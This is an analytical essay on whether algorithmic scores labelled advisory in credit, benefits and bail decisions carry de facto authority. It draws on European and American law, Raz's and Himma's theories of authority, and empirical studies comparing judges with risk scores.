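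The timing is weak evidence that the score caused the refusal, because a bank will also quickly refuse someone who lost his job last month, whatever his score. Using the timing to decide who has to prove what makes more sense, because a borrower can find out that SCHUFA sent a score and that the bank then refused him, but cannot see why the bank refused. SCHUFA can't see that either, so to rebut the presumption it will probably need evidence from its customers that they would have refused the same person without the score. Few banks are likely to have run a comparison that could show this.

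If the four claimants succeed, the tables from 2023 will not be enough, but the federal judges left the Dresden court to decide how detailed the explanation must be. SCHUFA has since introduced a new score with twelve published criteria.

Austrian courts face a similar dispute. In June the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the country's highest administrative court, considered a case in which a company asked whether it had to explain itself merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. Under the German approach it would not, because there has to be an actual decision, though the borrower gets help in linking that decision to the score.

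### Germany's new scoring law

German lawmakers have used the exception for decisions that national law authorises. Parliament passed a new section 37a of the data protection act on 17 April 2026, according to the Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026). The Bundesgesetzblatt published it in May as part of a consumer credit law, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), with effect from 20 November.

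The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) sets out Section 37a and the reasons for it. The section lifts the ban in Article 22 for scores that predict how someone will behave under a contract, and for credit agencies' scores of people's ability and willingness to pay. But it forbids producing these scores from certain data, including age, sex, name, address, social media data, and payments into and out of bank accounts. Agencies must tell people on request which criteria they used, how they weighted the most influential ones, what the score means, and who received it. These limits apply whenever someone produces or uses such a score, so as the law is worded, a bank cannot avoid them by having an employee sign the refusal.

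People can also contest a decision that rests on a score, give their own view and have a human decide. To estimate what this would cost, the committee assumed eight million enquiries a year, 5% of them with a result that was not positive, and challenges from 5% of those people, which makes 20,000 challenges. It allowed 15 minutes for each, including the time to obtain the data and write a reply. A review could take longer, but 15 minutes is enough to correct a wrong entry and hardly enough to reconsider whether someone will repay a loan. Each company also reviews only its own decision, so an employee at SCHUFA can change the score but not the lender's decision.

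The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to the draft because excluding statistically relevant data can make predictions worse, which does not help consumers either. That may be true of accuracy on average, but the committee was more concerned that using addresses can lead to discrimination. The old law had allowed their use as long as they were not the only data. The government also defends scoring itself, arguing that companies are generally free to choose their customers and that well-founded credit checks help customers who pay reliably.

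### Guidance that officials treat as binding

American courts faced the same problem earlier with advice written by people. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it before it can bind the public. Guidance is exempt because, in principle, nobody has to follow it. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance on how state officials should review air pollution monitoring in permits for power plants and factories. In the last paragraph, the EPA described the document as "intended solely as guidance".

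Power companies and industry groups sued, and in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) a federal appeals court in Washington set the guidance aside. It held that a document is binding for practical purposes if the agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and state officials to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply. The judges dismissed the last paragraph as boilerplate and wrote that the rest "reads like a ukase", a decree by a Russian tsar.

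This test comes closer to de facto binding force than "draws strongly" does, because it considers what people expect to happen if they depart from the advice. The caseworker whose manual calls a score "for information" would have a good argument under this test that the score is binding, since auditors open only the files in which she disagreed with it. The test would not help a borrower in OQ's position, because it applies only to government agencies and its remedy is a proper rule-making procedure. An agency that consults the public first can make the same instruction openly binding.

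The same court later gave more weight to form. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), it accepted that applicants for mining permits might feel pressure to follow EPA guidance, but it refused to treat the guidance as a binding rule, because nothing in it legally required them to follow it.

### Sentencing guidelines after Booker

Federal sentencing guidelines give a judge a range in months, based on the offence and the defendant's record. They were mandatory until *United States v. Booker* (2005), when the Supreme Court held that they violated the right to a jury trial because judges, rather than juries, were finding facts that raised the maximum sentence. To fix this, the Court made the guidelines advisory.

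Judges still have to calculate the range correctly and consider it. Under later rulings, they need a stronger justification for a large departure from the range than for a small one, and an appeals court may presume that a sentence within it is reasonable. Disagreeing with the range therefore takes more work than agreeing with it, as it did for a Polish counsellor who changed a profile.

*Peugh v. United States* (2013) concerned how much force such advice has. Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud in 1999 and 2000. The guidelines at the time recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but by his sentencing in 2010 the range had risen to 70 to 87 months, and the judge gave him 70. The Constitution forbids increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. The government argued that the new guidelines had not increased Peugh's punishment, because the judge was free to ignore them.

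The Supreme Court ruled five to four for Peugh. The majority relied on the procedural hurdles to departing from the range and on data showing that sentences tend to move with the range. Since 2007, judges had gone outside the range without a request from the prosecution in fewer than a fifth of cases. A higher range therefore created a significant risk of a higher sentence. That risk was enough for Peugh to win, and he did not have to prove that his own judge would otherwise have been more lenient. In the Loomis case, by contrast, the Wisconsin court had accepted the trial judge's statement that the risk score made no difference to the sentence.

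The dissenting justices thought that a range that judges may reject cannot change the punishment for a crime. In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), the Court came closer to their view when it held that nobody can challenge the guidelines as unconstitutionally vague because they only guide a judge's discretion. The same advice can therefore count as law for one constitutional protection and not for another. In *Peugh*, the Court considered how likely the advice was to lengthen a sentence, while in *Beckles* it considered whether the advice fixed the sentences a judge could impose.

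### Statutes that ask for a human

Modern rules on automated decisions have to draw this line in advance, for thousands of firms, and they word it very differently.

| Rule | Test | What it looks at |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The output replaces human judgement, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | Mostly form: the weight in the firm's procedure |
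| California privacy regulations | The firm decides without a person who understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Form and practice |
| California employment regulations | The system makes a decision or helps a person to make one | Any use of the tool |
| UK data protection law | There is no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision | Practice, but with little definition |
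| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | A system for a sensitive use escapes the strict rules if it does not pose a significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence decisions | Mostly form: the intended use |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to understand the output, disregard it and override it | Form: the ability to override |

New York's law requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring and promotion tools and to notify candidates. An employer can avoid these requirements by giving the tool's score and an interview equal weight, because the score then does not outweigh every other criterion. But if a busy manager gives all ten interviewed candidates four points out of five, the tool's score alone determines their ranking, although on paper it counts for half.

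California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027, are harder to avoid. They cover important decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must analyse the output and other relevant information, so just clicking "accept" is not enough. But a firm can train a reviewer, give her the authority to change decisions and then send her 200 files a day. The regulations would still apply because she could not analyse them all, but a regulator would need time logs or her testimony to find out.

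The state's separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law even to systems that only help a person decide, so adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. Signing without looking should not count as meaningful involvement. The answer is less clear for a bank employee who reads each file but nearly always follows the score. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling, but it does not bind them because the CJEU issued it after Brexit.

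Under the EU AI Act, the supplier initially decides whether Article 6(3) exempts a system from the strict rules, and must document why. The supplier can describe the tool as preparation for a human assessment, even if its customers later follow the output every time. Systems that profile people, such as SCHUFA's credit scoring, don't qualify for the exemption. The strict rules were due to apply to such systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

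Article 14 works differently because it requires a human reviewer, so having one does not exempt a system from it. The supplier must design the system so that reviewers can override it and stay aware of automation bias, and the organisation using it must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Poland's profiling software would have met much of this standard, since counsellors could see each result and change it, though they almost never did. Article 14 does not limit how many files one reviewer may have.

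## Can a tool that claims no authority have de facto authority?

A tool that claims no authority can have de facto authority under one of Joseph Raz's definitions, provided its users believe that its output is entitled to settle the matter, but not under another, because nobody has claimed for the tool a right to rule. In most offices where staff find a score hard to refuse, however, the managers have the authority, and the score only shows which of their instructions applies. Where the pressure comes from voters or juries, who give no instructions, nobody has authority over the decision.

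Whether a tool has de facto authority depends on why people follow it, but a court can find that the tool's output settles a decision without asking why. A robber's demand also settles what the victim does, and the robber has no authority.

### Raz's two definitions

In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Raz distinguishes de facto authority from the mere ability to influence people. Someone who has it "must either claim that he has legitimate authority or be held by others" to have it, so other people's belief can be enough. Suppose a retired head nurse visits her old ward and tells the staff that she no longer has any say there. If they still move patients when she suggests it, because they think she is entitled to decide, she has de facto authority without claiming it. A score marked "advisory only" could have authority in the same way.

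Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) describes de facto authorities as claiming a right to rule and succeeding in ruling. By this definition, the nurse and the score have only influence. Himma's *Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right* (2026) draws a similar view from another of Raz's books, that someone with de facto authority claims a right to direct people and is effective in imposing her will on them.

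Readers of Raz disagree about how much an authority's claim to legitimacy matters. Martin (2023), in *Raz's appeal to law's authority*, reads him as requiring this claim, a belief in the authority's legitimacy, or both, and thinks the belief matters more. Subjects need a reason to go along, whereas a ruler may know that he has no right to rule. According to Spector (2019), in *A Pragmatic Reconstruction of Law's Claim to Authority*, Raz holds that every legal authority necessarily claims legitimacy, a view that many commentators have criticised. Defining authority by this claim suits the state, which was Raz's main subject, and he had little reason there to consider an authority whose makers deny that it has any.

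Whether a score has de facto authority also depends on whose belief in it counts. In a passage that Martin quotes, Raz first says that a de facto government needs its claim acknowledged by enough "sufficiently powerful people" to keep control. He then says that a person has de facto authority only if the people under it regard him as legitimate. If the managers in an office, who hold the power, believe in a score but the clerks under it do not, the score meets the first condition but not the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the looser view that belief by an important group, such as state officials, can be enough.

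A clerk who thinks a score is accurate has a reason to believe what it indicates. The score has practical authority over her only if she thinks it is entitled to settle what she does.

### The tool has only influence

The simplest answer is that a score influences people without having authority over them. This assumes that authority works through commands and that a command takes two parties. Adams argues in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority* that someone who gives a command intends to bind the hearer, and that the command succeeds only if the hearer recognises this intention. A command that the hearer takes for a joke or a request fails. A scoring program doesn't intend to bind anyone, and the managers who wrote "for information" in the manual have said that they don't intend to either.

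The answer also has to explain why people follow the score so closely. Adams's explanation is that it is often rational to defer to someone who has no standing to demand it. Kant's neighbours, for example, may have planned their day around his regular walk. A day he spent indoors could have upset their plans, but he had no authority over them and need not have known that they depended on him.

Relying on a score completely is different from obeying it, though one objection is that "influence" is too weak a word for people who have stopped forming a view of their own. Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk, and even if they had thrown the clocks away and relied on the walk alone, they would not have been obeying him. An office could test for the difference by telling staff that the score has been no better than a coin toss since March. Clerks who relied on the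 score would stop using it, but those who took it as an instruction would keep holding payments until a manager changed the rule.

A better objection is that the cutoff is a value judgement, not an estimate. If a clerk holds a payment at 15 because the manual says staff normally do, she is deferring to whoever chose that cutoff. So the influence answer works well for a bare prediction but much less well for a recommendation.

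### The tool has authority because people treat it so

Someone who accepts the either-or definition can reply that a score has authority wherever staff or supervisors regard its output as entitled to settle the case. This is plausible, since many clerks in Polish job centres treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, and a supervisor reviewing a file could easily ask only what result the computer gave.

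Himma (2024) raises a conceptual objection in *The Nature of Authority*, arguing that authorities tell people what they must do, and that only certain beings can tell anyone anything in this sense. A school guidance counsellor who says "you simply must apply to university" is giving advice, however she words it. The holder of authority must be aware of itself and others and able to communicate with them. In Himma's view, dogs meet this part of the test, but plants and boxes do not. The holder must also reason about its own ends and feel, not just imitate, a preference for some outcomes over others. A program that adds up points for missed appointments meets almost none of these conditions.

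Himma allows that a court or legislature can issue directives as a collective agent, so authority need not belong to a single person, but it must still belong to some person or group.

In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) argue that a text can be law even if whatever produced it had no intentions. They describe an ordinance in Porto Alegre, Brazil, that a city councillor generated by giving ChatGPT a 49-word prompt. He kept its origin secret until after the council had adopted it, because he thought his colleagues would otherwise have refused to vote on it. If authoritative texts don't need an author with intentions, an authoritative recommendation might not either.

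The example shows less than that, because the ordinance's words bound nobody in Porto Alegre until the council passed them. Rabanos and Spaić say that who counts as an authority in law depends entirely on the rules of the legal system. A legislature could therefore pass a law that gives a program's output binding force. Himma would presumably reply that the legislature was then the authority. The two sides would agree about what citizens had to do and disagree mainly about whose directive it was.

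Himma's thesis is meant to describe how people now use the word "authority", with help from dictionaries, and Himma accepts that such truths change when usage does. This is a weakness, because if people start seriously calling algorithms authorities, the thesis may stop being true, and it cannot be used to show that they would be mistaken.

Martin gives a better reason for caution in replying to Raz, who argued that anything people sincerely regard as a legitimate authority must at least be capable of being one. Martin's reply is that people can misapply concepts. Someone may sincerely call a spider an insect because it is small and has no backbone, but spiders still cannot be insects. Similarly, a clerk who says "the computer has decided" may be wrong to think a program is the kind of thing that can have authority.

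Raz's non-moral conditions for being capable of authority are not very demanding. As Rabanos and Spaić summarise them, the holder must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to identify a directive without weighing the reasons for and against it. "Hold at 15 or above" meets the second condition better than most statutes do. Rabanos and Spaić add that the holder must be able to issue directives, and whether a score can do so is in dispute. One can therefore consistently say that the score itself has authority, but only by assuming that it can issue directives, which may be a confusion.

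### The authority belongs to the organisation

When a traffic light turns red, drivers stop, but nobody thinks the lamp has authority over them. The highway authority has made a rule that drivers must stop at red, and the lamp shows when the rule applies. A score of 16 may work the same way. The managers have instructed staff to hold payment on claims that score 15 or above, and the software identifies those claims.

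Himma's account of authority explains how managers can give such an instruction without ever calling it one. The account concerns only de facto authority. A claim of right, in Himma's sense, is a claim that rules which already govern a group give someone the right to direct its members. The rules of a league give a referee that right. The claim can be morally worthless, since the boss of a criminal gang has authority over its members too. It counts as plausible, and so can support authority, under three conditions:

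1. It rests on rules that the members know or could find out.
2. The members accept the claim or acquiesce in it, and comply often enough for the claimant to achieve at least some of what she wants.
3. The members understand that the others accept it or acquiesce in it too.

Someone accepts a claim of right if she regards it as morally legitimate. She acquiesces if she concedes it by going along with it, however reluctantly.

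The benefits office meets all three conditions. Employment contracts let managers decide how staff handle claims, staff go along with this, and they can see that their colleagues do too. Himma also says that people can usually infer a claim to authority from the circumstances, so managers need not state it. If managers require a written justification for every departure from the tool's advice and send auditors to read it, labelling that advice "for information" does not cancel their claim to authority. The American judges who dismissed the Environmental Protection Agency's disclaimer as boilerplate reasoned similarly.

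One way to find out whether authority belongs to a tool or to the organisation is to replace the tool. Staff who are following their managers will follow new software immediately, whereas a new official has to win people's acceptance. American mortgage lenders seem like such staff, since they could apply the same minimum score of 620 to a rival of FICO once the buyers of their loans accepted it. US immigration officers also overrode their tool only slightly more often after the agency removed the option to release people, although other changes at the time make that case harder to interpret.

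The first condition requires rules that staff could find out about. Suppose auditors quietly open only the files that depart from the score, and nobody outside the audit team can know this. The audit then gives managers no authority over how clerks use the score, even if some clerks have heard a rumour about it, because those clerks are acting on a suspicion.

Managers may also go beyond their powers. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. If the reported target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection existed, managers were steering those decisions despite that promise. But the gang boss example suggests that a group's internal rules can be enough for de facto authority, even if the law forbids what the boss orders. The care coordinators could have been under de facto authority that was also unlawful.

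Finally, perhaps nobody in the office decided where to set the line. Suppose the software came with it set at 15 and no manager ever looked at it. The managers are still responsible for the rule that staff normally follow the line, but the number came from a supplier who has no right to direct anybody in the office. This fits the organisation answer, but it means people can have authority without having thought about what they are ordering.

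### Nobody has authority, and a threat does the work

Hostages generally do what their captors say, but nobody would say that this gives the captors authority over them. Himma calls what the captors have a bare power. A clerk who follows the score only because she fears the auditors might seem to be in a similar position, since her reason to comply is the same kind that a robber gives.

Himma would not draw that conclusion from the penalty alone, because he thinks every authority relies on one. His Detriment Thesis holds that a directive is authoritative only if an unwelcome consequence backs it and is likely to deter enough disobedience for the authority to get at least some of what it wants. The consequence can be mild, such as a failing grade from a teacher.

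Himma's argument for the thesis starts by asking why an authority needs to claim a right at all. Nobody needs permission to say "you must do this", any more than to say that the sky is blue. But a judge needs permission to send a defendant to prison, because the same act would be kidnapping if anyone else ordered it. So the right that authorities claim must be a right to impose consequences, and without consequences there would be nothing for the claim to justify.

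The thesis is quite radical when applied to an office. It implies that if managers dropped the audit and every other consequence of ignoring the score, they would have no authority over how clerks use it, even if every clerk kept following it out of loyalty. Himma similarly says that someone who does what a charismatic person wants is acting on suggestions she remains free to disregard.

Adams gives an example that counts against the argument. Strangers sometimes tell smokers in the street, "Stop smoking!" The stranger can't punish anyone, but smokers commonly reply with something like "Just who do you think you are?" They object to the stranger's assumption that he may give them orders. Himma makes an exception for etiquette and could call this a breach of it, but bad manners don't seem to explain why the smoker asks about the stranger's position and not his tone. A claim to direct someone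 apparently needs a justification even when no penalty follows.

The Roman Senate is a similar case. Hannah Arendt renders a phrase of the historian Theodor Mommsen as advice that one may not "safely" ignore, which suggests a danger. Wilfried Nippel, in the conference collection *The Concept of Authority* (Pasquino and Harris, 2007), translates it as advice that one cannot "properly" avoid, which suggests a duty. Nippel reports that magistrates were expected to bring every important matter to the Senate and follow its advice, and that nobody can say whether the advice was binding in law or only in fact. Roman magistrates had no effective police force. In 138 BC a consul told a crowd demanding action on the price of corn that he understood the public good better than they did, and they fell silent. Himma could attribute their silence to the consul's charisma, but the Senate's standing lasted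 for centuries and did not depend on one man's personality.

A penalty therefore neither proves nor rules out authority. It matters more whether the people who can impose it claim a right to direct the decision. Himma says he has often parked illegally in front of police officers, knowing he would get a ticket, but would never defy a gunman. An audit is usually more like the parking ticket. The clerk took the job, her managers have a recognised right to check her work, and she can decide that a claimant is worth the trouble of an audit.

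The threat answer works much better outside the workplace. American judges adhered more closely to a risk score's advice to detain just before they faced re-election. Voters had not told them to follow the score, and most had probably never heard of it. The same is true of jurors who may later hear that a radiologist overruled a correct warning. Voters and jurors can make it risky to depart from a tool, but they do not claim a right to decide the case, so the judge and the radiologist are under pressure without being under anyone's authority.

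Fannie Mae's position is less clear. Its contracts let it make lenders buy back loans that broke its rules, which looks like authority the lenders agreed to. But lenders also kept to the 620 credit score cutoff because they could not sell loans below it, and refusing to buy a loan is not the same as giving an order.

### Three clerks

The four answers differ most clearly when people do the same thing for different reasons. In each of these invented cases, a clerk in the benefits office holds payment on a claim that scored 16, although she sees nothing wrong with the claim.

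| Case | Does the score have authority, on the either-or definition? | Does the office have authority, on Himma's account? |
|---|---|---|
| She trusts the score | No, if she only thinks it is accurate | Only if managers have also told her to follow it |
| She distrusts the score but fears an audit | No, unless her supervisors' belief is enough | Yes, if she concedes that managers may run the audit |
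| Everyone wrongly thinks the others believe in the score | No, because nobody believes in it | Not without a claim of right by the managers |

A clerk who has worked with an advisory score for years may follow it because she knows that it finds errors she misses. If she learned that it had become unreliable, she would stop following it. The score influences her but has no authority over her, just as Kant had no authority over the neighbours who were said to set their clocks by his daily walk.

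The clerk's case changes if she also thinks the office was entitled to make the score decisive. She would then hold the payment even when she trusted her own reading more, because the procedure requires it. The sociologist Max Weber described this kind of authority. As Cyr (2019) explains in *Functional and Existential Authorities*, Weber thought that people regard rule over them as legitimate when they accept the principles behind the ruler's claim, and one such principle is that the orders follow from consciously made rules. Sociologists who follow Weber call authority "legitimate" if people accept it, which is roughly what philosophers mean by de facto authority. The clerk's belief concerns the office and its rules, so the score itself has no more authority than the traffic light.

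The frightened clerk thinks the score is useless. Whether she is under authority depends on what she concedes. Himma distinguishes giving in to a demand from conceding that someone has a general right to make demands. If she grumbles that the rule is stupid but that the managers run the place, she has acquiesced in their claim, and the office has authority over her. If she thinks the auditors are abusing their position and complies only until she finds another job, her situation is closer to the hostage's.

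The clerk's files will look the same whether she holds cases at the line of 15 because she accepts the rule or because she fears being punished. A researcher might learn more from how she explains the line to a new colleague, since "you have to hold those" refers to a rule and "they'll come after you if you don't" refers to a danger. The difference also matters to the managers, because a clerk who accepts their right to set the rule will probably follow it even in cases that auditors never see, while one who doesn't will look for ways around it, such as changing the answers that produce the score.

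Whether the score itself has authority over her depends on whose belief counts, which is unsettled. Her supervisors may sincerely think that its output settles the matter, and they have the power to enforce it. That would be enough to give the score authority under Raz's sentence about powerful people. This seems strange, since she regards the score as worthless. It is simpler to say that supervisors who believe in the score are using their own authority to make her follow it.

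In the third case there are twelve clerks, no audit and no target. Each clerk privately thinks the score is worthless but believes that the other eleven respect it, so nobody says anything, and all of them hold payments that score 15 or above. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Nobody regards the score as entitled to decide, so it has no authority even on the either-or definition. But if a researcher asked the clerks how people in the office saw the score, all twelve would say that their colleagues regarded it as authoritative.

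The office has no authority here either. Its managers have claimed no right to make staff follow the score, so the clerks have no claim to accept. The clerks also face no real threat, because the disapproval each fears from the others does not exist. The score is still binding in practice, and none of the four answers explains this very well. The influence answer comes closest, but the clerks are influenced by what they imagine about each other, not by the score.

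If the managers now introduce an audit, the clerks' opinions of the score stay the same. But all twelve acquiesce in the managers' right to check their work, and each correctly understands that the others do too. That satisfies Himma's third condition, which requires only that members understand the others to accept the claim or acquiesce in it. The office would then have authority over how the clerks use a score that none of them believes in.

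The two versions would also differ if the clerks saw an anonymous poll showing that all twelve thought the score worthless. Clerks without an audit would probably start paying the sound claims within days. Clerks with an audit would know that their colleagues agreed with them, but they would still face the auditors.

### What staff surveys measure

An office that asks its staff whether a tool is useful won't learn whether they follow it because they think they should or only because they fear the consequences. Polish counsellors complied with a profiling tool that many job-centre staff thought useless, but that doesn't show whether they saw the ministry as entitled to their compliance or merely as able to cause trouble. Someone can think a tool useless and still think she ought to follow it, as a soldier can with a pointless order. People may also misjudge how much a tool affects them, as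 participants in Green and Chen's experiment seem to have done.

To separate the four answers, a survey would have to ask about standing as well as about trust:

- Would you still follow the score if you learned that it was less accurate than you are? A clerk who says no is relying on it as information.
- Who could tell you to stop following it? If she names a manager, she locates the authority in the organisation. If she cannot think of anyone, she may be treating the score itself as the authority.
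- Are managers entitled to question you for departing from it? If she says no but always complies, the threat answer is the most likely one.
- What do you think of the score, and what do your colleagues think of it? A gap between the two answers across the whole office would reveal pluralistic ignorance.

Such answers could be misleading. A clerk who is afraid of the auditors has a reason to say in a head office survey that she trusts the score completely, so staff could appear to trust the tool most in the office where the threat is strongest. An outside researcher who can promise anonymity would get better answers, and could check claims of trust against what clerks did after the office announced a fault in the software.

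## Do the algorithms decide better than the people who follow them?

Staff who follow a score because they trust it usually assume it is more accurate than they are. In bail cases, the best evidence suggests that scores are more accurate than most judges. In one large American city, about 90% of judges did worse than a simple point score when they overrode it, and about 10% did better. But in a randomised trial in Wisconsin, the score alone would have imposed more needless bail than the judge did. Both findings can be true, mainly because the first study compared how well judges and the score rank defendants by risk, while the second study's result also depended on where the score's designers had put the cutoff.

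### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts never learn how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and banks never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so it is hard to compare their decisions with an algorithm's. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them fail by missing court or committing a crime. An algorithm would also release 80, including 70 of the people the judge released. Seven of those 70 are among the 12 who failed. The judge jailed the other ten, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from seven to 17 failures, and it does better than the judge only if fewer than five of the ten would have failed.

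The judge may have jailed the ten people for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat to a witness, so they might not have behaved like released people with the same score. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance in Virginia, they assumed that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score.

Randomly assigning cases to judges is a better solution because strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants. The people a lenient judge releases show how some of those a strict judge jails would have behaved if released.

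### What the score predicts and what the official decides

Even a perfect prediction may not settle what the right decision is. Judges also consider punishment and deterrence when they sentence an offender, so a sentence that seems to be based on a bad forecast may be based on a good forecast and another aim. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. Because the problem is smallest in bail decisions, the best comparisons of algorithms and people come from there, and their results do not simply carry over to sentencing or nursing-home care.

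*Judging facts, judging norms* describes a related assumption, that a system which predicts facts is the right kind of support for judging what should be done. In bail, that judgement includes choosing the cutoff.

The recorded outcome can also differ from the one that matters. Police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that the gap between offending and arrest is not random. Suppose 10% of residents in each of two districts commit a crime, but police catch 50% of offenders in the first and 20% in the second. The recorded rates are 5% and 2%, so a tool trained on arrests will treat people in the first district as two and a half times as risky. A judge who treats both groups alike would be right about their risk of committing a crime, but a study that measures crime by arrests would count this as a mistake. Missed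 court dates are a better measure because they depend much less on where the police patrol.

### Simulated gains in bail

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) built a machine-learning model to predict what defendants would do if released, and compared it with judges' decisions. They relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried several assumptions about how the defendants would have behaved if released.

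If courts had followed the model and jailed the same number of people, crime would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, they could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without an increase in crime, but they could not have achieved both results in full. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates, although the simulated reductions covered every category, including violent crime.

The judges' main weakness was distinguishing high-risk defendants from very high-risk ones. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk instead of jailing the next most dangerous people. Judges also put too much weight on the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor and jailed low-risk people accused of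 something serious.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model only to imitate the judges, and it reduced crime more than the judges did. It had learned the judges' general habits but not their inconsistencies from one case to the next.

The simulations assume that judges always follow the model, but real judges do not always follow their tools. The results also depend on assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve. Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data with looser assumptions about judges' goals, and estimated that at least 20% of judges systematically mispredicted misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where they made such mistakes was a clear improvement. The benefit of replacing all of their decisions depended on how one weighs jail against crime.

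### Sixty-two judges and a point score

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm they had never seen. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges who saw an algorithm's score and could override it. The study covered 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges were to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again.

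A judge may override a score because she disagrees about who is dangerous, or because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers wanted. Only the first reason tests her skill at prediction, so the researchers compared each judge with the score at her own release rate. If she released 85% of defendants, they asked how many would have misbehaved if the court had released the 85% with the lowest scores.

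Some defendants were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew a line through the points and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for different score cutoffs to estimate the misconduct rate at each release rate if the score alone decided who was released.

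On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher with the judges' overrides than with the score alone. The judges' decisions were also worse, on average, than releasing the same number of people at random. About 69% of judges did worse than chance, although the margin of error on that figure is wide.

Across the whole city, judges released about 830 of every 1,000 defendants, and 132 of those released (15.9%) misbehaved. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 147 (14.7%) would have misbehaved. The 170 detained defendants would therefore have added only about 15 cases of misconduct, a rate of 9%, so they seem to have been safer on average than the people the judges released. But the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the detained group may have been somewhat riskier.

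The 10% of judges who beat the score did not override it more often than the others, or for defendants who looked different on paper. They differed in how they used information that the score left out, such as the pretrial officer's notes:

- The weaker judges were too quick to detain people with an out-of-state address, which says little about risk, and paid too little attention to aggravating factors, which say more.
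- In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. The stronger judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.
- The stronger judges more often released people on conditions such as counselling or treatment, and less often asked for money.

Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges did well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

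To test whether the weaker judges were pursuing something other than low misconduct, the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes, only violent crimes, and then all misconduct weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar each time. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the score, but judges who did better on accuracy also tended to do better on fairness. The latest version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, in the *Review of Economic Studies*, reports the same 90%–10% split.

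### A trial in Wisconsin

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did less well in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published in 2025, analysed 1,891 first arrests in which chance decided whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation. The choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without paying anything. Ben-Michael and colleagues had given the full breakdown in a 2024 preprint:

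| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge required cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When the judge could see the PSA's recommendation, the judge agreed with it in about 75% of cases, rather than the 70% that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. Without seeing it, the judge disagreed with it in 30.1% of cases. Seeing it reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, so the switch fraction was about 19%. The judge's use of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% of cases to 25.6%.

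To find out whether the PSA improved decisions, the researchers had to count needless cash bail. Nobody can observe this directly, but because of random assignment, about the same share of defendants in both groups would have behaved if released on a signature bond. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 defendants got a signature bond and behaved when the judge didn't see the PSA, and 620 of 1,000 when she did. Seeing the PSA must then have spared 20 people needless cash bail, even though the total number of people given needless cash bail is unknown.

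The real trial showed no such improvement. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, found signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

The PSA never decided a case alone, but the researchers could still compare its recommendations with the judge's decisions. Where the two agreed, they were right or wrong together. Where the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the outcome is on record. The only unknown outcomes that matter are those of defendants who got cash bail against the PSA's advice. There were 89 of them in the group where the judge did not see the PSA. Even if all of them would have behaved on a signature bond, the judge imposed only 89 needless bails that the PSA would have avoided. The PSA would have required cash from 195 people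 whom the judge released on a signature bond. If only half of them stayed out of trouble, the PSA would have imposed about 98 needless bails that the judge avoided.

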